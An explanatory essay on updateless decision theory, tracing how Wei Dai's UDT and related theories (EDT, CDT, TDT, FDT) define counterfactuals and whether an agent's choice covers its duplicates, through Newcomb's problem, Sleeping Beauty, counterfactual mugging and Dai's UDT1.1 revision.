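# Counterfactuals in updateless decision theory and responsibility for duplicate agents

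## What is a counterfactual in decision theory, and what counts as a duplicate?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how an agent should choose. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Dai treated a choice as the output of a program, which can run in more than one place. Most work in decision theory, the branch of philosophy and mathematics that studies what an agent ought to do given its beliefs and aims, treats a choice as one event in one place. If a second machine runs the agent's program with the same data, it gives the same answer. So an agent that settles what its program returns seems to settle what its duplicates do as well, which raises the questions of how far it chooses for them and whether it is responsible for what they do.

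### Expected utility and the rule behind "if"

Take a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam, an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. She rates the four possible outcomes by how much she wants them, and decision theorists call such ratings utilities. Passing without any work gets 5, passing after studying gets 1, failing without any work gets −2, and failing after studying gets −8. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

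- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study. In the calculation, her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the mistake of treating that chance as fixed. A student might argue that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well stay in bed.

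But the student will only do one of the two things. Whichever she does, the other line of the calculation describes a week that never happens, and she cannot look up how that week went. She needs a rule for filling it in. A counterfactual, in the broad sense that matters for decision theory, is the answer such a rule gives to the question of what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes the general formula as

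U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) · V(O),

where V(O) is the value of outcome O and Cr_A(O) is the probability the agent gives to O on the supposition that it does A. Most decision theories fit this formula. They differ over what it is to suppose that one does A.

We can suppose something in at least two ways, which Schwarz's textbook illustrates with an example about Nazi Germany. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never used any. But if Germany had succeeded in building them, he would probably have used them. In the first case we add a claim to everything we already believe, and in the second we change one event and work out what would have happened next.

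### Conditioning on the act, or intervening on it

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first kind. The agent treats "I do A" as news and sets Cr_A(O) equal to the conditional probability P(O | A), which is P(O and A) divided by P(A). It then picks the act that would be the best news. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if the agent already knows it will not do A, then P(A) is zero and the conditional probability is undefined, because the division becomes 0/0.

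Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second kind, in which the agent intervenes on the act. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adopts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent has a diagram of what causes what. It sets the variable for its own act to A, recalculates everything causally downstream of that variable, and leaves the rest alone. Pearl writes this operation as do(A). Philosophers often express a similar idea with possible worlds: to find out what would happen if the agent did A, they consider all the worlds where it does A and pick the one most like the actual world. On the standard account, as Kment describes it, that world matches ours until just before the act and then departs from it by a small violation of the laws of nature. Unless causation runs backwards in time, the past stays (almost exactly) as it was.

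The two rules agree in the student's case because studying is related to passing only by helping to cause it. They can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted what the agent will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Should the agent take only the opaque box, or both?

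The twin prisoner's dilemma has no predictor. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. For the purest version, let them be two copies of one deterministic program with identical data. With the dollar amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem:

| The agent's act | Predictor foresaw one box / twin cooperates | Predictor foresaw two boxes / twin defects |
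|---|---|---|
| Takes one box / cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes / defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, an agent following EDT calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking two boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. With these payoffs, it would take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05 per cent.

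An agent following CDT holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. If the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of p. The same calculation, with p as the probability that the twin cooperates, leads the agent to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An EDT agent facing a perfect copy compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

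Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Defenders of two-boxing argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. They accept that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that one-boxing is the rational choice. People who fly business class are also richer, but buying the ticket didn't make them so. On this view, one-boxers simply had better options. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality. It responds only to what the agent will do, so any agent who predictably takes one box will find it full. They add that a CDT agent told of the problem in advance would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, so CDT itself gives a reason to doubt the agent's later choice to two-box.

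EDT also has a problem case. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence that the agent has the lesion, so an EDT agent may give up something it enjoys without lowering its risk. Some defenders reply that the agent would already notice its craving, so smoking would give it no further evidence about the lesion. If the reply works, EDT permits smoking, but it works only if the lesion acts through something the agent can notice.

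In the twin case, if both copies run the same deterministic program on the same data, and neither machine breaks down, they cannot act differently. The $1,001,000 and $0 cells of the table therefore describe outcomes that will not happen. The CDT agent still uses those cells because it varies its own act while holding its twin's fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defends this on the grounds that cooperating is a sign that the twin cooperates but does not cause it to, and that a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can vary the output of the procedure both twins follow, instead of its own physical act. UDT takes a similar approach, but has its own definition of what would follow from a given output. That definition requires exact meanings for "program" and "output".

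### Program, input, output and policy

Dai used three letters to describe an agent. S is the fixed program that produces its choices. X is the input, which Dai wrote represents "all of your memories and sensory data". Y is the output, or the choice itself. A possible world is a larger program, the world program P, that runs S at one or more points and continues according to what S returns.

In Dai's scheme, an agent's memories are part of the input X, just as its current perceptions are. We ordinarily think of memories as part of the person who is choosing, but here they are part of what the chooser receives. An agent that remembers a childhood in Lisbon and an agent that remembers one in Oslo can therefore be the same program run on two inputs. The definition doesn't require memories to be true, so a fabricated memory also counts as input.

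A policy specifies what the program would return for every input it might get. McAllister (2011) writes it as a function f from the set of possible inputs to the set of possible outputs in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement of Dai's posts. Suppose a program can wake in a red room or a blue room, and can answer yes or no. There are two outputs but four policies: yes in both rooms, no in both, yes only in red, and yes only in blue. The program's answer in the red room does not by itself show what it would have answered in the blue room.

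This division is clear in software but less clear in brains, which change their own workings as they learn, so nobody can point to where the procedure stops and the memories start. Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of well-defined input and output channels among the basic difficulties for any agent that is part of the world it acts on. Treating a human as a program with an input is therefore an idealisation, and some disputes about duplicates are about where to draw the line between program and input.

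### Kinds of duplicate

A duplicate is another run of the agent's program. If the program is deterministic, two runs on the same input must return the same output, for the same reason that two working calculators agree on 6288 + 1048. They agree even if they are light-years or centuries apart and no signal passes between them.

Two copies that run the same program on different inputs are not guaranteed to give the same output. The copy in the blue room may say no while the copy in the red room says yes. They still share a policy, but whether that is enough for one of them to choose for the other is a much harder question. Different memories count as different inputs, so this case covers most of the duplicates one might worry about in practice, such as a copy that woke up an hour ago and has been looking around since.

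A predictor can create a duplicate unintentionally by running the agent's program on the input the agent is about to receive. That simulation is a run like any other, although it happens earlier and inside her machine. She may not need a simulation, and Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a "twin" inside the predictor's mind even when she has only an accurate mental model of the agent. In one of Dai's examples, a few lines of Python, the world program calls a prediction function on S and a particular input. Dai left the body of that function blank and said that the agent must work out how accurate it is. Simulating an agent is therefore different from forecasting it well, and strictly only the simulation is a duplicate.

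Dai also allowed for near copies of S, such as a different program that always agrees with S or one that agrees with it only on some inputs. Schwarz's textbook gives an example with people who merely think alike, a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent is 80 per cent confident that its partner will choose as it does. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both keep silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight. The EDT agent expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years from confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years from silence, so it keeps silent. It would confess if its confidence were below two thirds. EDT therefore treats similarity as a matter of degree, and any correlation can affect the expected outcomes. A theory built on programs needs a standard for how similar two procedures must be before one choice covers both, and it is not obvious what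 that standard should be.

### Sleeping Beauty and two rules for counting oneself

Duplicates also make it harder to assign probabilities, because an agent may not know which duplicate it is. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gives the standard example. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and between the wakings they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. In the usual version, the first waking is on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell which day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

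*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares the Sleeping Beauty problem with the incubator, a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the incubator, Beauty does not exist before the coin toss. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two copies of her, in separate but identical rooms, if it lands tails. In terms of programs, the two problems have the same structure, because in both of them one program runs twice on the same input if the coin lands tails.

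There are two competing rules for answering this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer first takes the ordinary probability of each world, then treats herself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to her "reference class", the group of observers relevantly like her. Here the reference class is all the wakings in the experiment. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, all of which goes to the single heads waking. Tails also has probability 1/2, which is split between two wakings, so each gets 1/4. On SSA, then, the probability of heads is 1/2.

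Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as randomly chosen from all the observers she might be, across every possible world. There are three: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. Each of these wakings has a 1/2 chance of happening, so each gets an equal weight of 1/3. Only one follows heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

Repeating the experiment does not decide between SSA and SIA. In 1,000 runs, the coin will land heads about 500 times. Those runs produce about 500 wakings and the tails runs about 1,000, so the coin is heads in half the runs but at a third of the wakings. Which frequency matters depends on whether Beauty should aim to be right in as many runs as possible or at as many wakings as possible. The rules still disagree if Beauty learns that it is Monday. SIA then gives her 1/2 for heads, which seems right for a fair coin,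 while SSA gives her 2/3, which many people find hard to accept. Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* rejects both the 1/2 and the 1/3 view in favour of a hybrid.

Even if Beauty settled on a probability, she would not yet know how to bet. She can be nearly sure that she will bet the same way in her other waking, if there is one. Whether she may use that fact depends on whether she follows CDT or EDT. Armstrong observes that SSA with EDT generally leads to the same decisions as SIA with CDT. How she should bet also depends, he writes, on whether she bears "responsibility" for the whole result of the decision she and her copy make jointly, or only for her share of it.

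### Three things "responsible for a duplicate" can mean

Armstrong uses "responsibility" in an arithmetic sense, but people who hear that an agent is responsible for its duplicates usually take it to mean something else. We can distinguish the meanings with a case in which two copies of one program each mind a shop, receive identical inputs, and return "rob the till".

In one sense, the agent is responsible for the second theft if its choice determines what the other copy does. This is a counterfactual claim that if the program had returned "leave it alone", neither till would be empty. A causal decision theorist denies that the agent's act affects what the other copy does. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the answer may depend on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

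In another sense, the agent is responsible for the second theft if it takes that theft into account when deciding. Whether it does depends on what it wants as well as what it controls. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a wholly selfish agent can take great interest in what its twin does, because its own million depends on it, and give no weight to what the twin is paid. Conversely, an agent may care a good deal about a duplicate that receives a different input, and send it money, without determining anything the duplicate does.

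The remaining sense of responsibility is moral, and concerns whether anyone may blame the agent for the second theft. Neither of the other answers settles this. The other copy had the same reasons and the same chance to think them over, and it committed the second theft itself. But someone who built and released a copy might deserve blame for what it does, even on inputs where the copy's choices are unrelated to the builder's.

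## How does updateless decision theory say what would happen if the agent chose otherwise?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai began by asking the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code S and an input X and must return an output. Running S to find the output won't help, because the question is what S should be. So Dai asked what the consequences would be if S, on input X, returned Y instead of some other output Z. He answered first for programs, treated as mathematical objects, and then extended the answer to the physical world.

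### Computational and logical consequences

Suppose a program P runs S on input X and uses the result. If S returns Y, then P receives Y, and anyone who can read P can work out how the rest of the run differs from one in which P receives Z. Dai called these differences the computational consequences of Y.

We can write the twin prisoner's dilemma as a short world program. It runs S on X to get the first twin's move, runs S on X again to get the second's, and pays out according to the usual table. Both runs return the same move, so an agent that traces the program has only two results to compare. If S returns "cooperate", each twin gets $1,000,000, and if S returns "defect", each gets $1,000.

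S's output can also affect a program P′ that doesn't run S, if P′ runs one of the near copies that Dai allowed for, such as a program S′ that always agrees with S. Dai called these more general effects logical consequences. S′ may also match S only in part, for example by returning only the first bit of S's output.

A predictor might run a copy of S on X, in which case the agent could find the effect of its choice by tracing her program. Another predictor might use a different, shorter program that happens to reach the same answer. The agent would then have to prove or guess that her program and S give the same answer to see that its choice affects her prediction, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of programs.

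A possible world is a program that runs S, so the agent's wishes about the physical world have to be translated into preferences about how that program runs. Dai described doing this faithfully as a major open problem.

### The formula for the chosen output

An agent usually doesn't know which world it is in, so Dai gave S a whole list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is a complete record of one way a program might run. The agent's utility function U rates combinations of histories, with one history for each program on the list. In principle U could be quite complicated, for example if the agent wanted things to go well in at least one world and didn't mind which. In the simpler case, what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, and U splits into a weight w for each world and a utility u for the history in that world:

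U = w1 · u1(E1) + w2 · u2(E2) + …

The weights function as probabilities, but in Dai's construction they are part of the agent's preferences, and S keeps the same weights whatever input it receives.

The agent also can't trace every program to its end. Dai assumed that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes a candidate output and returns a probability for each combination of histories. He left open how such a subroutine would work. McAllister writes this probability as M(X, Y, E), where E is the combination of histories, and requires the probabilities to add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then

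EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

summed over every E. S returns whichever output has the highest value. This is UDT1, Dai's 2009 version of the theory.

The weights in U represent the agent's uncertainty about which world is real. M represents its uncertainty about how the programs run, which is uncertainty about mathematics. An agent may have a predictor's complete code and still not know what the code will return. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Dai wasn't sure that an agent should weight utilities by logical probabilities at all, and called the rule a temporary placeholder.

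M also involves a counterfactual, because it has to give the probability that the programs would run in a certain way if S returned Y, even when S will not return Y. The formula uses these probabilities but doesn't specify how to find them. In small examples, we can find them by replacing each run of S on X with Y and working out the result. For an agent reasoning about its own code, the lack of a method for finding them is the main gap in the definition.

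### Why the agent doesn't update

A Bayesian agent that receives X discards the worlds in which it would not have received X, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add to 1. Dai's formula has no such step, hence the name "updateless". The agent still responds to evidence, because X determines which runs its output can affect.

For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It gives weight 0.3 to a world with a dark sky and rain, 0.1 to a world with a dark sky and no rain, and 0.6 to a world with a clear sky. Carrying the umbrella lowers its utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 10. The input is "dark sky". S never receives that input in the clear-sky world, so the agent's utility there is a constant c, whatever S would return on that input.

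- Carry: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.6c = −0.4 + 0.6c
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6c = −3 + 0.6c

Carrying the umbrella is better by 2.6 for any value of c. A Bayesian agent would drop the clear-sky world and divide the other two weights by 0.4, which gives −1 for carrying the umbrella and −7.5 for leaving it at home. This changes the figures but not their order, because the agent has only removed a constant and divided by a positive number. The LessWrong writer cousin_it (2010), in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, agreed with a reader who explained the name by saying that changing what S returns on X alters only the terms for programs that might run S on X, and that this restriction replaces the update.

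Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. It then scores the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, or of one minus that probability if the ball is white. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far. Each order in which the ten balls can be drawn is a possible run, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 runs, and the agent wants the highest average score across them.

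Consider its answer p when the input is a single red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in 1,008,000. In the orders that begin with white, S never receives this input. So p affects only

806,400 · log₂(p) + 1,008,000 · log₂(1 − p),

which is highest when p = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so Bayes's rule gives the same answer. In Dai's sample run the first seven balls were red, red, white, white, red, red and red. The agent's predictions before those draws were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and it then gave 0 for each of the last three balls, which were all white.

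### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods can disagree when what S returns on X affects a world in which the agent doesn't receive X. The standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is completely honest and can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid when asked.

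Nesov had Omega ask for the money on tails. Dai's code swaps the two sides, so that Omega asks on heads, and starts the agent with a balance of $100. In the heads world, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails world, the program calls a function that predicts what S returns on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If the prediction is always right, the balances are:

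| S's output on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT1 agent that values money in proportion to its amount therefore pays. Dai noted that the prediction doesn't have to be perfect, as long as paying makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and r the probability that it does so if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000q and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r, so paying is better whenever q exceeds r by more than one percentage point.

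An agent that updated on seeing heads would ignore the tails world, compare paying $0 with paying $100, and keep its money. But before the toss, and before Omega examined it, the same agent would have accepted an offer to bind it to paying.

The payment is strange because the UDT1 agent knows, when it hands over the $100, that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing back. It pays for the sake of a run of its program, or a prediction of one, in a branch that did not occur. The agent in that branch would have received the $10,000 but has nothing to decide, since Dai's code never runs S on the input "tails". If Omega predicts by simulation, the run that wins the prize receives the input "heads" in a world where the coin landed tails.

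In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. When the agent reaches the city, it has nothing further to gain by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it should pay anyway, since agents who would refuse almost always die in the desert. This is easier to accept than paying Omega, because the hitchhiker has at least got its life in return, while the agent who pays Omega knows when it pays that it will get nothing for its $100.

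Dai gave two reasons for taking the other branch seriously. The first is that the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure also exists physically, in which case the tails world is real and someone in it gets the money. The second is that an agent might care directly about how certain computations turn out, whether or not anything physical runs them. Dai thought we couldn't rule out either possibility, and suggested that a general decision theory should assume Tegmark's multiverse by default. Someone who believes in a single world, and cares only about that one, would need a different reason to pay. The most obvious reason is that paying was the better plan before the toss, but people dispute whether that still matters afterward.

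A reader of cousin_it's post objected that an agent in a casino should notice whether it is in the heads world or the tails world, and that it seemed unwise to keep acting from its earlier ignorance. Another reader replied that a UDT agent uses its evidence to work out what its decision affects. I think this reply works for ordinary gambling. The cards in a blackjack player's hand are part of the input, so S can take another card on one hand and stop on the next. What the player wins on other hands doesn't depend on how it plays this one, so the terms for those hands cancel, as the clear-sky world did. Such terms fail to cancel only when something in another world responds to what S does on the present input, as Omega does. Even so, cousin_it was "on the fence" about accepting the theory.

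### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai wrote his post partly because he had given up hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky would soon publish a theory of his own, called timeless decision theory (TDT). Later that year, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) gave the rule: choose the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

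where the sum runs over outcomes O and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow".

Like a CDT agent, a TDT agent intervenes on a causal diagram, but it sets the variable for its computation's output rather than the one for its physical act. It cuts that variable off from whatever would normally determine it and recalculates everything downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the predictor's earlier prediction are both downstream of the computation, so they change together and the agent takes one box.

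Yudkowsky argues for including abstract computations in causal diagrams with the example of two calculators, made in the same factory on Earth and set to work out 123 × 456. We inspect both completely, without doing the calculation ourselves, and send one to Mars and the other to Venus. The rules of causal diagrams imply that if neither of two events causes the other, and we know all their common causes and nothing about their joint effects, learning about one tells us nothing more about the other. For example, if two sealed envelopes contain copies of a letter we have already read, opening one tells us nothing new about the other. But when we see the calculator on Venus show 56,088, we learn what the one on Mars will show. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram is missing a common cause, which is the result of 123 × 456 itself.

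He had another reason for cutting the output off from its causes. Suppose an agent can choose between an action worth 6 and an action worth 7, and knows that it always picks the best one. It might reason that if it chose the action worth 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, which is a contradiction. An agent that intervenes on its output can't reason this way, because the intervention blocks inferences from the output back to the reasons for it.

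Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares later set out, uses the same kind of intervention. Let P be the agent's beliefs, G its diagram of what depends on what, x its observation and V the value of the outcome. The FDT agent chooses the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The variable FDT(P, G, x) represents what the agent's decision function returns on those inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if they both compute it, so that both would change if its output changed. Correlation alone isn't enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The smoking lesion is also only correlated with the agent's decision, since it doesn't compute anything about it. An FDT agent therefore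 smokes, although it also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

UDT and TDT treat observations differently. The TDT formula conditions on the rest of the universe and recalculates only what lies downstream of the output. In Parfit's hitchhiker, arriving in the city is downstream of the decision to pay, so the TDT agent pays. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is not downstream of anything the agent does, so the formula, read literally, holds it at heads, and the agent refuses to pay. In 2009, Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among the problems TDT left unsolved.

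The FDT agent uses its observation x to select which variable to intervene on, and doesn't condition on x. When asked for $100, it sets its function's output on "heads" and leaves the coin at even odds. This gives the same expected values as Dai's calculation, $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing, so the agent pays.

FDT needs the diagram G to show what depends on a mathematical fact, but nobody has a general method for drawing such a diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. According to Soares, Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper partly because Dai does not endorse its focus on causal diagrams and wants to use ordinary conditioning under logical uncertainty instead. On Dai's approach, the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including "S returns Y on X", and conditions on that statement as an EDT agent conditions on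 its act. M(X, Y, E) is then the probability of E given that S returns Y on X.

Dai confirmed that he prefers conditioning because it seems simpler and more elegant, and said he knew of no compelling argument for the diagrams. He also accepted that the evidential version has unresolved problems. It doesn't automatically block the inference that whatever S returns must have been the best option. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a conditional version of FDT, but note that it lacks a formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement. Each approach therefore depends on something that nobody yet knows how to supply in general. The two approaches give the same answers in cases such as the twin prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging, where the description specifies the dependence.

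### Which duplicates the choice covers

Dai's S, on receiving X, searches the world programs for every place where they run S with input X. The choice directly fixes all of those runs and no others. Anything else it affects, it affects through them or through a logical relation to them. If S returns Y on X, this is what follows for other processes:

| Other process | What follows from S returning Y on X |
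|---|---|
| Another run of S on X | It returns Y |
| A different program that always agrees with S, run on X | It returns Y, though the agent may be unable to prove this |
| A program that returns the first bit of S's output on X | It returns the first bit of Y |
| A rough forecast of S on X | Some forecasts may become more likely |
| A run of S on a different input | Nothing directly |

On Yudkowsky's reading, a UDT agent counts every instance of its computation that has received exactly the same inputs, whichever world is real. This includes an instance that Omega imagines in a universe where the third decimal digit of pi is 3. The agent doesn't have to work out which instance it is before it chooses. As cousin_it put it, "You're all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are.

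In another way the definition is very narrow, because the input includes everything the agent remembers and perceives. Take the two copies who mind identical shops and each rob the till. If one hears a car door slam and the other doesn't, their inputs differ, and the first copy's output no longer directly fixes what the second one does. The first copy's mathematical intuition may still treat the two outputs as closely related, since a car door has little to do with theft, and then the first copy will take the second till into account. But Dai's 2009 definition doesn't guarantee this, because S chooses an output for one input at a time, whereas in his 2010 revision S chooses a whole policy.

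## Does an agent choose for duplicates whose memories differ from its own?

When Dai explained how UDT1 would handle a problem, he often said that it finds the best possible program and then returns what that program would return on the input received. As defined, however, UDT1 compares outputs only for that one input. Dai had assumed that the two procedures would give the same result, since the agent takes account of logical relations between its own output and those of its other runs. His February 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, describes a small game in which the two procedures can give different results.

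### A game for two runs with different inputs

A world program runs S twice, once on the input 1 and once on the input 2. Each run returns A or B. If the outputs differ, each run gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. Both runs want the total to be as large as possible, so they have no conflict of interest. S has four possible policies:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each run gets | Total |
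|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $0 |
| A | B | $10 | $20 |
| B | A | $10 | $20 |
| B | B | $0 | $0 |

The two runs can't communicate to agree on their choices beforehand, so a UDT1 agent that receives input 1 has to estimate what the other run will do. The expected value of returning A is $20 times the probability that the other run returns B if this one returns A. The expected value of returning B is calculated the same way, with A and B swapped.

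If the agent reasons that the other run is a copy of itself and will probably do the same thing, both outputs look nearly worthless. If it has no idea what the other run will do, each output is worth $10, and if it is sure that the other run will do the opposite, each is worth $20. As long as its estimates treat A and B alike, the two outputs tie. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically then returns A on input 1 and, by the same reasoning, on input 2, so neither run gets any money. Tossing a coin would help a little, since two independent tosses differ half the time, giving an average total of $10.

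The two inputs differ, unlike in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so the agent has no guarantee that both runs will return the same output. Even if it knew exactly how the outputs were related, it would not know which run should return A.

Several readers replied that the game is easy, and one explained how he would solve it. Dai answered that of course somebody can make the right decision, but he wanted to know whether an agent could make it by considering logical correlation alone. He was looking for an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other problem it might face. Another reader pointed out that the labels are arbitrary. If we swap the names of the second run's outputs, the game rewards giving the same answer, and the alphabetical agent wins, but only because of how the outputs are named.

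### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. The agent goes through every policy it could be following, works out how the world programs would run under each, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that policy returns on the input it received. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

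summed over every combination of execution histories E. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent's algorithm implemented f. If f* is the policy with the highest expected utility, the agent returns f*(X) on input X. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

In Dai's game, the policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" tie at $20. The tie is harmless because neither run uses its input in the calculation, so both make the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they break it alphabetically, both choose "A on 1, B on 2", and each gets $10.

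UDT1 can also fail when one policy is clearly the best. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

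Suppose a UDT1 agent assigns probability q to its other choice being green and treats q as independent of what it does now. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses green only if q is above one third. If it strongly expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and if it does so both times, it gets $5 instead of $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares all four policies and presses green both times, since that pays $10, while red both times pays $5 and the two mixed policies pay nothing. Demski and colleagues add that UDT1 would always press green if the two occasions looked exactly alike, so it goes wrong only because the agent knows which occasion it is on.

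UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree whenever the expected total is a sum of terms that each depend on the output for a single input. The agent can then maximise each term separately, as it did with the umbrella and the urn. In Dai's game and the button example, the value of one output depends on what S returns on another input, so choosing outputs one at a time can produce a poor combination.

### Was the revision necessary?

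McAllister argued in a later discussion on LessWrong that UDT1 could already win Dai's game. UDT1 leaves the mathematical intuition M unspecified, so he supplied one. On input 1, his M assigns probability 1 to A leading to a total of $20 and B leading to nothing. On input 2, the payoffs are reversed. An agent with this M returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, and so wins the $20.

Nesov objected that this was cheating, because McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then built them into the agent's mathematical intuition. McAllister replied that he was only proving that such an agent exists. Dai had not explained where mathematical intuition comes from either, so in McAllister's view the agent still counted as a UDT1 agent, and describing it did not require UDT1.1.

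He then tried to answer the objection by setting general conditions on M, including that it be certain and accurate about what follows from each output. He argued that in this game, only winning intuitions meet the conditions. But there are two such intuitions, one for each winning policy, and the builder must choose between them, perhaps alphabetically. McAllister was not optimistic that the method would work in general. Nesov answered that a mathematical intuition is a general algorithm for estimating how programs run, so a builder can't select its conclusions for each game. If nothing in the problem determines what the other run will do, the algorithm's estimate should be uncertain.

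Dai wasn't sure that McAllister had answered Nesov. He asked whether the conditions could extend to the harder problem of games with several players, and suggested that the discussion might be moot if they couldn't.

McAllister was right that the definition of UDT1 doesn't rule out success. But his intuition can predict the payoffs with certainty only if it assumes that the other run returns B when the agent receives input 1, and A when the agent receives input 2. Those two assumptions make up a policy. In his solution the builder picks the policy and stores it in M, whereas a UDT1.1 agent picks its policy by comparing the alternatives.

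### Two button games

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, argued that UDT1.1 corrects how UDT1 handles observations, and that this differs from choosing among Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. He gave two games to show the difference.

In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both pressing 1 is an equilibrium, because either player would lose $100 by switching alone, and both pressing 2 is a better one. If Alice and Bob run the same program and receive the same input, UDT1 chooses button 2, because whatever one of them presses, the other presses too, so the comparison is between $200 and $100. A critic replied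 that UDT1 succeeds here only because of an assumption about how the two choices are correlated. If Alice's room looks different from Bob's, that assumption needs a separate justification.

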